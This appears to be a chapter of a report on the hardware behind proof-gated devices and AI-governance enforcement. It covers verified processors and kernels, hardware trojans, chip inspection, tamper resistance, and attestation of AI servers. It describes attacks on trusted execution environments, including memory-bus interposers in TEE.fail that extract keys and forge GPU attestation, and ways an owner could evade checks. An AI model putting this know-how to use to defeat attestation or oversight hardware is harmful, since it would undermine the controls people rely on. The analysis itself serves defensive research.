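One of the benchmark tasks by Shu and colleagues involves a hardware proof small enough to follow in full. The circuit counts the items in a queue with four or five places, which one part of a chip might use to pass data to another. It has one bit for each place, so it records three items in a four-place queue as `1110`. Adding an item turns the first 0 into a 1, and removing one turns the last 1 into a 0. If the last bit is 1, the circuit ignores requests to add an item.

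That rule prevents overflow as long as the record is correct. A record with a gap, such as `1011`, would mean the count had gone wrong, so the circuit has an output named `bad` that turns on if a 1 follows a 0. The AI has to prove that `bad` stays off for a fixed number of clock cycles, between 20 and 23.

In each cycle the rest of the chip can ask to add an item, remove one, do both or do neither. Over 20 cycles that makes more than a trillion possible sequences. Instead of trying them all, a fixed program writes out the whole history as one logical formula, with separate variables for every bit in every cycle:

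`F = (the queue starts empty) ∧ (each cycle follows from the one before) ∧ (bad is on in some cycle)`

Any set of values that made `F` true would describe a way for the count to fail. The certificate proves that no such values exist, and a separate program checks the proof.

The guarantee depends on the checker and the program that translated the circuit into `F` both being correct. It also covers only 20 or so cycles, which a chip running at 100 million cycles a second completes in a fifth of a microsecond. For this circuit, a better argument covers any number of cycles. A four-place queue has only five records without a gap, and every request either changes one of those five into another or leaves it unchanged, so the count always stays right. But this argument covers only the count, because the circuit doesn't include the memory that holds the items. If that memory stored an item that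 the counter had refused, the queue would overflow while `bad` stayed off.

### A proof checker on a proved processor

Lööw and colleagues joined Silver to CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves like the original program. They proved a single theorem that covers every layer from what a program is supposed to do down to the processor's Verilog. One of the programs they ran on Silver was a verified checker for formal proofs. The core of a provable contract, a verified proof checker running on a verified processor, has therefore existed since 2019.

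Silver took about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiled in two or three seconds, which is roughly 5,000 times as long. At that ratio, a proof that an ordinary computer checks in a millisecond would take Silver five seconds, too long for the drone in the earlier example, which had about 3.3 seconds to spare. Silver ran on an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits the user configures after buying it, and it finished each instruction before starting the next. Its designers planned a faster version.

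The theorem also allows a program to run out of memory and stop after producing only part of its output, so a gate built this way would have to treat anything except a complete acceptance as a refusal.

Lööw and colleagues list what they still had to trust, including the software that checked their proofs, their model of Verilog, the commercial tool that configured the FPGA, the circuit board and its memory, and a Python script on a second processor that loaded the program. Joining the layers also exposed an error in the older proof of the compiler. Its assumption about how addresses line up in memory was self-contradictory, so the theorem applied to no machine until they corrected it.

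Other groups have proved more elaborate processors correct. *Kami* (Choi, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, 2017) verified a family of multicore designs for RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use. The cores share memory, and each starts an instruction before finishing the last one. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) proved an application, its device drivers, a compiler and a RISC-V processor correct in one theorem. They wanted a single theorem because bugs tend to appear where two layers meet and their developers have made slightly different assumptions.

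### The seL4 kernel and the HACMS helicopter

If the checker shares its processor with other software, it also depends on the *kernel*, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors. They also showed that seL4 can prevent one program from reading another's data, except through timing.

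The American defence research agency DARPA tried this kind of software on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Professional attackers easily took over an ordinary small quadcopter. After researchers rebuilt its software, the attackers had six weeks and the full source code but found no way in. In a later test on Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, which used seL4, the attackers started with control of the camera software but could not get from there to the flight controls.

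Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, concludes from HACMS that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs, and that in this domain "the defender just wins". The red team's few weeks of failed attacks are weak evidence for this on their own, because a more capable attacker might succeed. The proofs are better evidence, but they covered only some of the vehicles' software. Dalrymple limits the claim to software, excluding supply-chain tampering and electromagnetic or physical attacks. Dalrymple also says that the drivers for Nvidia's AI chips still need to be added to seL4 and verified.

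### Proofs that AI wrote in 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro called seL4 the product of "gargantuan effort" and argued that AI would have to do such work quickly and at scale. That has begun to happen. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a 6,657-line teaching operating system, on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer with eight cores running at once and power that can fail at any moment. AI agents helped write the proofs under close human direction. The project took 102 days, which is less than seven person-months even if both authors worked on it every day.

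The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of xv6, compared with about 23 per line of code for seL4. Some of those lines only transcribe the processor model and the compiled programs. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, an agent later translated the whole proof into Lean, which halved its length and made checking about five times as fast.

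The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler. It guarantees that no ordinary program, however hostile, can corrupt the kernel's memory, and a gate would need this kind of protection from the AI it supervises. However, the theorem restricts what the system may output but doesn't guarantee that it will output anything, so a device that relies on a fallback needs a further proof that the fallback will run. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets, such as a signing key.

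Similar methods now work for circuits. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of a proof about a processor design whose cores rearrange instructions to save time, as fast commercial processors do. The proof holds for any number of cores. The researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions themselves and let the agents change the intermediate steps freely, since these don't affect the final theorem.

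In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) went further towards a physical chip. In five weeks, one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions directed agents that produced application code, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor, and sent the processor's design to a shared manufacturing run. No human wrote any of the circuit description or reviewed any proof. The log for the mathematical part records more than 250 mistakes caught, and Hickey reports that no incorrect proof got through. The guarantee is a chain of separate links, the last of which uses an automatic solver to compare the circuit description with the version for the factory. A reader therefore has to check that each link starts where the previous one ended.

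Several of these projects found errors in their specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model that the standard's own organisation maintains. The agents working on the multiprocessor found that its specification allowed the wrong behaviour and proposed the correct fix. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) proved 131 lemmas about its description of the instruction set, but still needed the official test programs to catch misreadings of the standard. People will therefore have to keep testing specifications even when AI writes all the proofs.

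### What a design proof leaves out

An instruction set defines what each instruction computes but usually doesn't specify how long it takes. Suppose a lock compares a 12-digit code with the correct one digit by digit and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who can measure the delay learns how many digits were right, and needs at most 120 guesses instead of a trillion. The lock computes the right answer every time, so a proof that its answers are correct would not reveal the leak. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, similarly extracted secrets through the side effects of instructions that processors had started and then abandoned.

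Checking a formal proof involves no secrets, so timing leaks do little harm to the checker. An attacker who knows how it reached its result still needs a valid proof. The leaks are a problem because they could reveal the keys that the chip uses to sign its reports or decrypt its data.

Faults are more dangerous to the checker. A disturbance in the power supply can make a chip skip an instruction, possibly the one that refuses a command. The proofs described here assume that every transistor switches correctly. Designers can add a second processor that repeats the work and raises an alarm if the results differ. They can prove that this arrangement catches any single fault of a specified kind, but the proof does not cover an attacker who causes a different kind of fault.

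The theorem about Silver covers the design only down to the Verilog. To make a permanent chip, engineers would still have to turn that Verilog into gates and a layout. Commercial tools can check that the gates match the Verilog, but the factory works from the layout, and no theorem can establish what the factory made.

### Where a trojan can get in

A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. It might leak a key, disable the chip when it receives a signal or, in a proof-gated device, make the checker accept a false proof.

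| Stage | How a trojan could enter | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit description | An employee or an AI system adds it | Proof against the instruction set |
| Licensed blocks | A supplier includes it in a ready-made part, such as a memory controller | Access to the source, and a proof about it |
| Design tools | The software that produces the gates or the layout inserts it | Comparison of input and output with an independent tool |
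| Masks | Someone alters the patterns after the designers hand them over | Comparison of finished chips with the layout |
| Foundry (the chip factory) | Staff alter the chips or swap some of them | Comparison of finished chips with the layout |

Proofs are most useful in the first three rows. Even there, a trojan could leak a key by varying the chip's power consumption while leaving every computed result correct, and the proof would still succeed.

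The hidden capacitor that Tegmark and Omohundro mention comes from A2, an attack that Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2016. They acted as a dishonest foundry and added one component, about the size of a single logic gate, to the layout of a complete processor. The component gathers a little charge each time a normally rare event occurs, and after enough of these events in quick succession it gives the attacker full control. The researchers had the chip made and showed that the attack worked. None of the ordinary benchmark programs they ran triggered it.

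A proof about the circuit description could not have caught A2, because the component was added after the description was complete. Including the component in the description wouldn't be enough either, because it works by gradually building up charge, and Verilog models of digital circuits represent only ones and zeros.

### Looking for changes under a microscope

A foundry can't hide an extra component from someone who takes the chip apart and compares every layer with the layout. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Bochum tested how well a simpler version of this check works. They photographed four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations of manufacturing, with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the design files. One team had secretly altered the design files in 40 places, so that each mismatch with the chip stood in for a trojan.

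The other team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were in the 28-nanometre chip, the most finely detailed of the four. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million *standard cells*, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip. A person could check those alarms in a few days. The results are encouraging for chips with features of these sizes, but the leading AI chips use much finer processes.

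The comparison checks for changes in shape, but some trojans don't cause any. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described trojans that alter only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without moving any wires. Another group later showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but only with extra work on each chip.

Inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip has the trojan, and one good inspection is enough to find it. A careful attacker would instead swap in a few altered chips. For example, a treaty partner that receives 10,000 chips might want a 95% chance that its random sample includes an altered one.

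| Altered chips in the batch | Chips to destroy |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 | About 295 |
| 10 | About 2,600 |

Sampling therefore works best against mass cheating. It could support an agreement to limit AI training, where a few dishonest chips among thousands would make little difference. It would be much less useful for DNA synthesisers, since a single machine with a false gate could be enough to make a virus. In either case, the distrustful party has to choose the sample itself, after the supplier has committed to the whole batch.

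### Open designs and split manufacture

An inspector needs access to a chip's design to check the chip against it. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit company lowRISC launched with other partners in 2019, publishes the circuit description, software and tests for a *root of trust*, the component on which confidence in the rest of a system depends. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton manufactures chips based on it. OpenTitan's main processor runs in duplicate to detect faults, as described above. Its engineers rely mainly on simulation and use formal tools for some parts, so the design doesn't have an end-to-end proof like Silver's.

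An open design lets rivals examine the same circuit description and propose corrections. To inspect a chip, a treaty partner would also need access to the files for the standard cells, memory and analogue parts in its final layout, which belong to the foundry or its suppliers.

Another remedy, *split manufacture*, hides part of a chip's design from the foundry, making it harder for the foundry to identify the part worth attacking. An advanced foundry prints the transistors and the lowest wires, and a trusted factory adds the remaining wires. But layout tools tend to put connected parts close together. In 2013 Jeyavijayan Rajendran and colleagues used this to correctly guess 96% of the missing connections in a set of test circuits. Split manufacture also conflicts with publishing the design, since a foundry that can download the complete circuit description has much less to guess.

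An FPGA offers similar protection without a second factory. The manufacturer doesn't know which circuit the buyer will load or where on the chip it will go, so it is hard to build in a trojan aimed at the proof checker. But anyone who can reconfigure the FPGA can replace the checker.

### Devices from rivals that must agree

Each side could also build its own checker, with the two wired so that the machine can run only if both accept the proof. If the United States and China did this, a trojan in the American chip couldn't get a false proof past the Chinese one, and vice versa, so neither country would have to trust or inspect the other's factory.

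Proof checking suits this arrangement unusually well because two sound checkers with the same rules and enough memory must produce the same result for the same proof. With two temperature sensors, the readings will always differ slightly, so someone has to decide how much difference to allow. The part that combines the checkers' results can be as simple as two switches in series, large enough for anyone to examine.

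As with the software checkers described earlier, the two chips should not share a design, or one bug could defeat both. They also need separate keys, because a trojan in either chip could leak a shared one.

The drawback is that either side can stop the machine by refusing every proof. With three suppliers and a rule that any two must accept, one dishonest chip can neither approve a false proof nor block a valid one, but two suppliers working together could approve anything. Requiring all three to accept prevents this as long as one of them is honest. The better choice depends on whether a wrongful refusal or a wrongful approval would do more harm. For a nuclear weapon or a DNA synthesiser, requiring all three seems right. An aircraft can't just stop in flight, so its owner might prefer two out of three.

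### Why an old factory may be better

Independent suppliers of advanced chips are hard to find, and chips from three different brands might all come from one factory. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and all three depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for their most advanced printing machines.

A small proof checker doesn't need that technology. A simple 32-bit processor fits easily on a chip made with a 130-nanometre process. This process was new around 2001, and factories in many countries can still run it. The larger parts are easier to inspect, and Puschner's team found every change in the three older chips it examined. Since 2020, Google and the American foundry SkyWater have published the design rules and standard cells for one such process, which removes much of the secrecy that hampers inspection of OpenTitan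 chips.

Such a chip would be slower and have little memory, so it suits machines that can wait while it checks a short proof, or that apply a simple rule approved in advance.

AI accelerators are the hard case because old factories can't make competitive ones. A slow, well-inspected checker could sit beside the accelerator and approve programs before they run, but a trojan in the accelerator could let rejected programs run anyway. Accelerators are also the hardest chips to inspect with microscopes, and few companies can make them.

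## Tamper resistance and its record under attack

Even if the factory builds a proof-gated device's chips exactly to the design, the owner can open, probe or freeze the device in private. Someone who extracted the keys the device uses to sign reports about itself could build an imitation that sent the right reports without following the rules. An attacker could also rewire the device to bypass the checker, as was possible with early nuclear arming locks, so the protection has to enclose the dangerous part as well as the checker.

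Engineers combine three kinds of protection:

- *Tamper evidence* leaves a trace of an attack, such as a broken seal.
- *Tamper resistance*, in its narrow sense, is a barrier such as a hard casing.
- *Tamper response* means that the device detects an attack and acts, usually by erasing its keys (zeroisation).

A seal is useful only if someone inspects it, and a casing only delays an attacker. Tamper response works when nobody is watching, but its sensors need constant power, usually from a battery. Erasing a key stops a machine only if the machine cannot run without it.

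### How a security module protects its keys

Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in *hardware security modules*, small computers in metal boxes. In the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson describes how the modules' designers responded to successive attacks. In early modules, opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. A maintenance engineer could disable the lid switch on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, makers were setting the core of the better modules in solid epoxy.

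The best modules also had a *sensor mesh*. In IBM's 4758, four overlapping zigzag conductors ran through a plastic sheet wrapped around the core, and the module erased its keys if anyone cut through them. An aluminium shield under the mesh blocked radio signals that might reveal what the processor was doing.

Modules need environmental sensors too. Memory chips can hold their contents for minutes without power if they are cold enough, so the better modules have temperature alarms. Keys stored in the same memory location for years can also leave a lasting imprint. In one module, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values when the power came back on.

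Any tamper alarm can go off by mistake. Anderson's team bought modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived, possibly because an aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (1996) describes a family of smartcard chips with a sensor for abnormally slow clock signals. Ordinary start-up fluctuations set it off so often that the card's operating system stopped using it.

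### The levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys, sets out four levels of security (Cooper and Schaffer, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, 2019). The physical requirements below follow the summary in AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
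| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the inner workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through openings, and erasure of unprotected keys if someone tampers with a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, plus protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

A level 3 device must react when someone opens its door, but not necessarily when someone drills through its wall. Under earlier versions of the standard, Anderson found a "huge gap" between levels 3 and 4, and experts could often break level 3 devices easily.

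The previous version, FIPS 140-2, also awarded its levels without requiring protection against *side channels*, such as power consumption, that can reveal a key. According to the Wikipedia article *FIPS 140*, critics say this gave buyers a false sense of security. FIPS 140-3 covers non-invasive attacks. NIST, which is responsible for the standard, set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list.

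### Smartcards and the IBM 4758

Pay-television companies were among the first to put secret keys in the hands of customers who wanted to extract them. Anderson and Kuhn reported that amateurs routinely broke smartcards. The materials for exposing a working chip cost $30. Professional chip-editing machines cost several million dollars, but attackers could rent time on them. A processor that a government signals agency had called "the most secure processor generally available" was also vulnerable. One vendor's marketing director said that customers weren't asking for anything more sophisticated, so the makers had little reason to improve their cards.

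The 4758 did much better. It was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the highest level of the original standard. Anderson and his students tried to break it from 2000 to 2005, but they never found a way to attack the hardware and did not break its formally verified operating system.

Attackers extracted the secrets through the banking application that most customers ran on the module. A programmer with access to the bank's computer could send a series of permitted commands that together made the module leak PINs or keys. Much of the weakness came from commands that IBM had kept for compatibility with older equipment. A gate that checks each command separately is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

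### ROCA and EUCLEAK

In 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed ROCA, a flaw in software that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. The software chose RSA keys from a small, regular subset of the possible ones, which made it feasible to calculate a secret key from the matching public key without touching the device. The researchers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would take at most $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

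The EUCLEAK attack, which Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab disclosed in 2024, required physical access to the device. The time Infineon's software took to produce a signature varied slightly with secret values, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the variation. Roche recovered a signing key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. The attack took a few minutes with the opened device, followed by offline computing, and the equipment cost about 11,000 euros.

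### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine and its operator. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory chips, which anyone with physical access to the server can unplug.

An attacker can place a circuit called an *interposer* between the memory and the processor to watch the encrypted traffic. Lee, Jung and colleagues demonstrated an early attack of this kind in 2020 (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*), with equipment that later researchers priced at about $170,000. Three attacks in 2025 used far cheaper equipment.

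*Battering RAM* extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. The attack used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work. *WireTap* obtained a key that SGX uses for *attestation*, signed reports on what software a machine is running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a review by an engineer who builds such systems, puts WireTap's cost at under $1,000 and the time it takes at under 45 minutes. With a forged report, the WireTap researchers joined a blockchain's test network and received a secret shared by its members.

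In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the attack to DDR5 memory, and therefore to current servers. They describe an interposer that a hobbyist could build from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had Intel's highest trust status, and could then sign false reports for unprotected machines. On AMD's latest servers, they recovered a signing key from a protected program. They also made a computer pass Nvidia's attestation for AI chips by presenting another computer's report, while the AI work ran unprotected.

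All three attacks exploit a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. The processors encrypt the same data at the same location identically each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the encryption in existing processors.

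| Attack | Time in use before disclosure | Evaluation | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758's banking software | About three years | Module certified at level 4 | Fixed some of the bugs |
| ROCA | At least five years | FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international certification scheme | Corrected the software; users had to replace keys or devices |
| EUCLEAK | 14 years | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations | Corrected the software; YubiKeys already sold cannot receive the fix |
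| WireTap and Battering RAM | About four years for the Intel servers | Physical attacks excluded from the makers' threat model | Declared the attacks out of scope |
| TEE.fail | One to three years | Physical attacks excluded from the makers' threat model | Declared the attack out of scope |

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position on physical attacks, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to address. A reader replied that a processor can hardly protect a whole server, which would need anti-tamper mechanisms like those in security modules.

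Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that AMD's design assumes that the cloud company's software can't be trusted but that whoever hosts the machine won't attack it physically. That may suit a bank that rents servers from a reputable company, but it doesn't suit enforcing a rule that the host has a reason to break. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) nevertheless cite SGX as an example of existing secure hardware.

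### New attacks and defences in 2026

In March 2026 a researcher reported extracting a "global wrapping key" from Gemini Lake, a line of low-cost Intel processors for personal computers. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher appeared to have tested machines without the latest security updates or the recommended settings, and that the problem did not affect TDX. But an attacker who owns the machine can skip the updates.

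In 2024 *BadRAM* broke SEV-SNP's protection with equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. AMD has responded, and Asad and colleagues report that its current built-in software checks for this kind of memory manipulation at start-up and includes the result in its attestation reports. Battering RAM defeated the defences available in 2025, so a check at start-up is not enough against hardware that changes its behaviour later.

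A more ambitious project, the Trustless TEE Initiative, is working on chips that would regenerate their key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing such a chip tends to destroy both the variations and the key. The developers expect the component that regenerates the key to take four years on its own.

### What certificates and unbroken devices tell a buyer

Certification has been a poor predictor of which devices would withstand attack. Evaluators repeatedly passed Infineon's chips without finding the EUCLEAK flaw. The 4758 is some evidence in favour of the highest certification level, but its certificate did not cover the way banks' commands could combine. The memory-bus attacks don't count against certification in the same way, because Intel and AMD had never claimed that their products could resist them.

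Anderson considers the best government and banking modules able to withstand all known types of physical attack. They have an advantage over server processors because the processor, memory and keys all sit inside one mesh. They also do fairly little, so they don't need a terabyte of memory or the cooling of an AI chip. The public record may overstate their security, though, since an intelligence agency that broke one would have no reason to publish the method.

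### When the owner is the attacker

According to Anderson and Kuhn, the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. The owner of an enforcement device has that access for years and can buy several copies to practise on. If one copy erases its keys during an attack, the owner can try again on another.

Giving each device its own key limits the damage from a successful extraction. If 10,000 machines shared a key and extracting it cost $1,000, the attacker would pay ten cents per machine. With independent keys, extracting all 10,000 would cost $10 million. Intel generates a separate SGX root key for each processor, according to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, and can revoke a key it knows was stolen. The report about Gemini Lake shows how this protection might fail, because the global wrapping key decrypts the individual keys. If the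 whole product line shares the wrapping key, as its name suggests, one extraction weakens every device in the line.

Separate keys help less against forgery, because a forger needs only one valid key. TEE.fail's forged reports worked for machines other than the one the key came from. Revoking a key helps only after someone notices that it has been compromised.

### Guards and inspections

Guarded sites make the attacks much harder. A Google data centre has armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so an outsider is unlikely to reach a server with an interposer. The 2026 review found that every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks already restricted, or began to restrict, who could run its machines. Flashbots, whose software was one of TEE.fail's targets, pointed out that the researchers had used a laboratory copy rather than its production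 system.

But the guards work for the data centre's owner. They protect a customer from intruders and dishonest technicians, but do nothing for a treaty partner who suspects the owner. Under a treaty, the guards and whoever controls deliveries and repairs would have to answer to both sides. A government may not even need to break in. According to the review, in 2023 US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records from companies and forbid them to tell the customer.

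Inspection could replace some of the guards. If inspectors examined a random 5% of a large fleet every month, they would have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one of 100 altered machines in the first month. A single altered machine would have a 54% chance of escaping inspection for a whole year. These figures assume that the alteration is still present at inspection. An attacker could remove the interposer after extracting the key, which took about 15 minutes in TEE.fail, and leave no visible evidence. Each server would therefore need a sealed enclosure that permanently recorded any opening, and inspectors would need to be able to tell a genuine seal from a copy.

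If three operators at separate sites run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but if they all hold the same secret, a thief can choose the weakest site. Rival proof checkers with separate keys provide this check without sharing a secret that could be stolen from any one of them.

### Proofs that a device will detect every attack

Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace this cycle of attack and repair with mathematical proof. They suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, and a precise contract stating when the device must warn the wider network and when it must delete its secrets. Their two goals differ greatly in difficulty. One is a design provably safe against "specified levels of attack", and the other is proof that the device will detect "every physically possible attack".

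The modest goal looks partly achievable. If the conductors in a mesh are 0.2 millimetres apart, simple geometry proves that any straight drill hole wider than that must cut one. The proof assumes that the attacker drills, but in 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov, then at Cambridge, showed that careful laboratory work could expose a live chip protected by wires in epoxy without setting off the tamper response. Engineers could add that method to the model and prove something stronger, but the proof would still cover only attacks that somebody had already thought of.

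A more basic problem for the larger goal is that some attacks leave nothing to detect. A receiver can pick up a chip's stray emissions without changing anything inside the device, so no internal sensor is certain to detect it. Engineers would instead have to prove that the emissions carry no useful information about the keys. The ROCA attack needed only a public key, and the attack on the 4758's banking software used only permitted commands. Ruling out those two attacks requires proofs about software, which engineers are much better at producing.

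### Self-destruction as a weapon

An attacker can set off a sensitive alarm just to disable the device, as with the protective skin on a nuclear weapon. A module that erased its keys below −20°C would resist a thief who tried to freeze its memory, but anyone with a freezer could disable it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that destructive responses risk "becoming a denial-of-service vector". They still favour such responses in some cases, and would extend them to destroying dangerous chemicals or biological materials if someone broke in. They argue that an attacker gains less from a device that destroys itself than from one captured intact.

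Accidental losses might be affordable. If a company had 100,000 AI chips and each gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, it would lose about 100 chips a year, or 0.1% of its stock. A saboteur could do far more damage by shutting down a data centre's cooling to set off the temperature alarm in every chip at once.

A chip that erases its keys without destroying itself can be recovered, but somebody has to load new keys. Banks divided their master keys between two or three people for this purpose, but Anderson found that managers often gave all the parts to the maintenance engineer to save trouble.

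The owner could also set off the alarms deliberately. A company that had broken an agreement might overheat its own chips so that they erased their records, then blame the cooling system. To guard against this, the devices would have to send their records to the other parties regularly.

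## How a distant party learns what a device is running

A device's records are useful to the other parties only if they can tell that the records came from a genuine device running the agreed software. They usually find out through *remote attestation*, in which a distant party, the *verifier*, checks a signed report from the device. The family and the travel agency can do this with Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock.

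### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Asad and colleagues describe the steps for AMD's server processors, which can run a *virtual machine* (a complete computer simulated in software) inside a trusted execution environment.

1. At the factory, AMD fuses secrets into each processor that no software is supposed to be able to read. The processor derives its signing key from these secrets and the version numbers of its built-in software.
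2. At start-up, a small security processor on the chip *measures* the virtual machine's software as it loads, by computing a cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*.
3. The verifier sends a challenge that contains a random number.
4. The security processor signs a report of about one kilobyte. It contains the measurement, the random number and the version numbers.
5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to a key for the processor family, and from there to AMD's root key.
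6. The verifier compares the report's contents with the values it expects.

The software loads in small blocks called pages, and each new hash includes the previous one:

`new measurement = hash(old measurement, page contents, address, type, permissions)`

Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final measurement. The measurement covers the operating system's kernel and the start-up files and settings, but not files that the machine opens later or code that it downloads.

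The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The same field can hold the hash of a key for an encrypted connection, so the verifier can confirm that the connection ends inside the machine that produced the report. The verifier should also keep its own copy of AMD's root key, since an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded key with a false one.

To know which measurement to expect, someone has to build the same software independently and get a byte-for-byte identical result. Even a different date stamp inside one file would change the hash.

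### A server with an Nvidia GPU

On most AI servers, the model and the user's data pass through both the CPU and the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that both chips therefore need a protected environment. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a *confidential-computing mode*, which encrypts traffic between the two and blocks the rest of the server from the GPU's protected memory.

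*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how such a GPU attests to its identity and state. Nvidia fuses an identity key into each chip. At start-up, the GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its reports. A program in the processor's protected virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates and checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The program compares these with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

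The distant verifier now needs evidence from both chips and some assurance that they belong to the same server. Without that assurance, a dishonest owner can present a GPU report from another computer, as the TEE.fail researchers did. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected machines, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for the whole server.

All of this depends heavily on Nvidia. Intel offers its own verification service for Nvidia GPUs, but even the version that runs locally gets its reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. A site without an internet connection can keep a local copy of that data, although Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says this requires an agreement with the company. A government that distrusted Nvidia or its home country could check little independently.

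Outsiders also cannot fully inspect the GPU. With the protection on, 1,042 of an H100's control registers still returned values to the rest of the server, and no public documentation explains what those registers do. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also found that some data in the channel between processor and GPU was unprotected, which could let an attacker reorder, repeat or drop some commands.

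### What confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same AI workloads with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs. When they configured the software well, confidential computing slowed a trained model by about 1–3%. It slowed training by 10–13%, because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they sent one another.

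Standard software did much worse. Protection hardly slowed the GPU's arithmetic, but in one widely used program for serving models it forced the GPU to wait at every step while its output was copied back, and throughput fell by 34–39%. A patched version running another model lost about 1% of its throughput in most tests.

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but they describe their configurations in detail and changed only the protection in each comparison. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection withstands attack. Their results suggest that slowdown is no longer a good reason to leave confidential computing off, at least for running models.

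### What a valid report establishes

A valid report shows only that a certain key signed a certain measurement together with the verifier's random number. If the key exists only inside a genuine chip, and that chip measures software correctly, the verifier can conclude that the chip started the measured software.

| Open question | How the owner or an attacker could exploit it | Evidence that would help |
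|---|---|---|
| Is the software correct? | The approved program contains a back door | A formal proof about the program |
| Has anyone subverted it since start-up? | An intruder uses a bug an hour later | A record of execution, or a proof that no input can corrupt the program |
| Where is the machine? | The owner ships it to another country | Timed signals or an inspection |
| Is there another machine? | Forbidden work runs on an unreported server next to it | Sales records, power use or an inspection |

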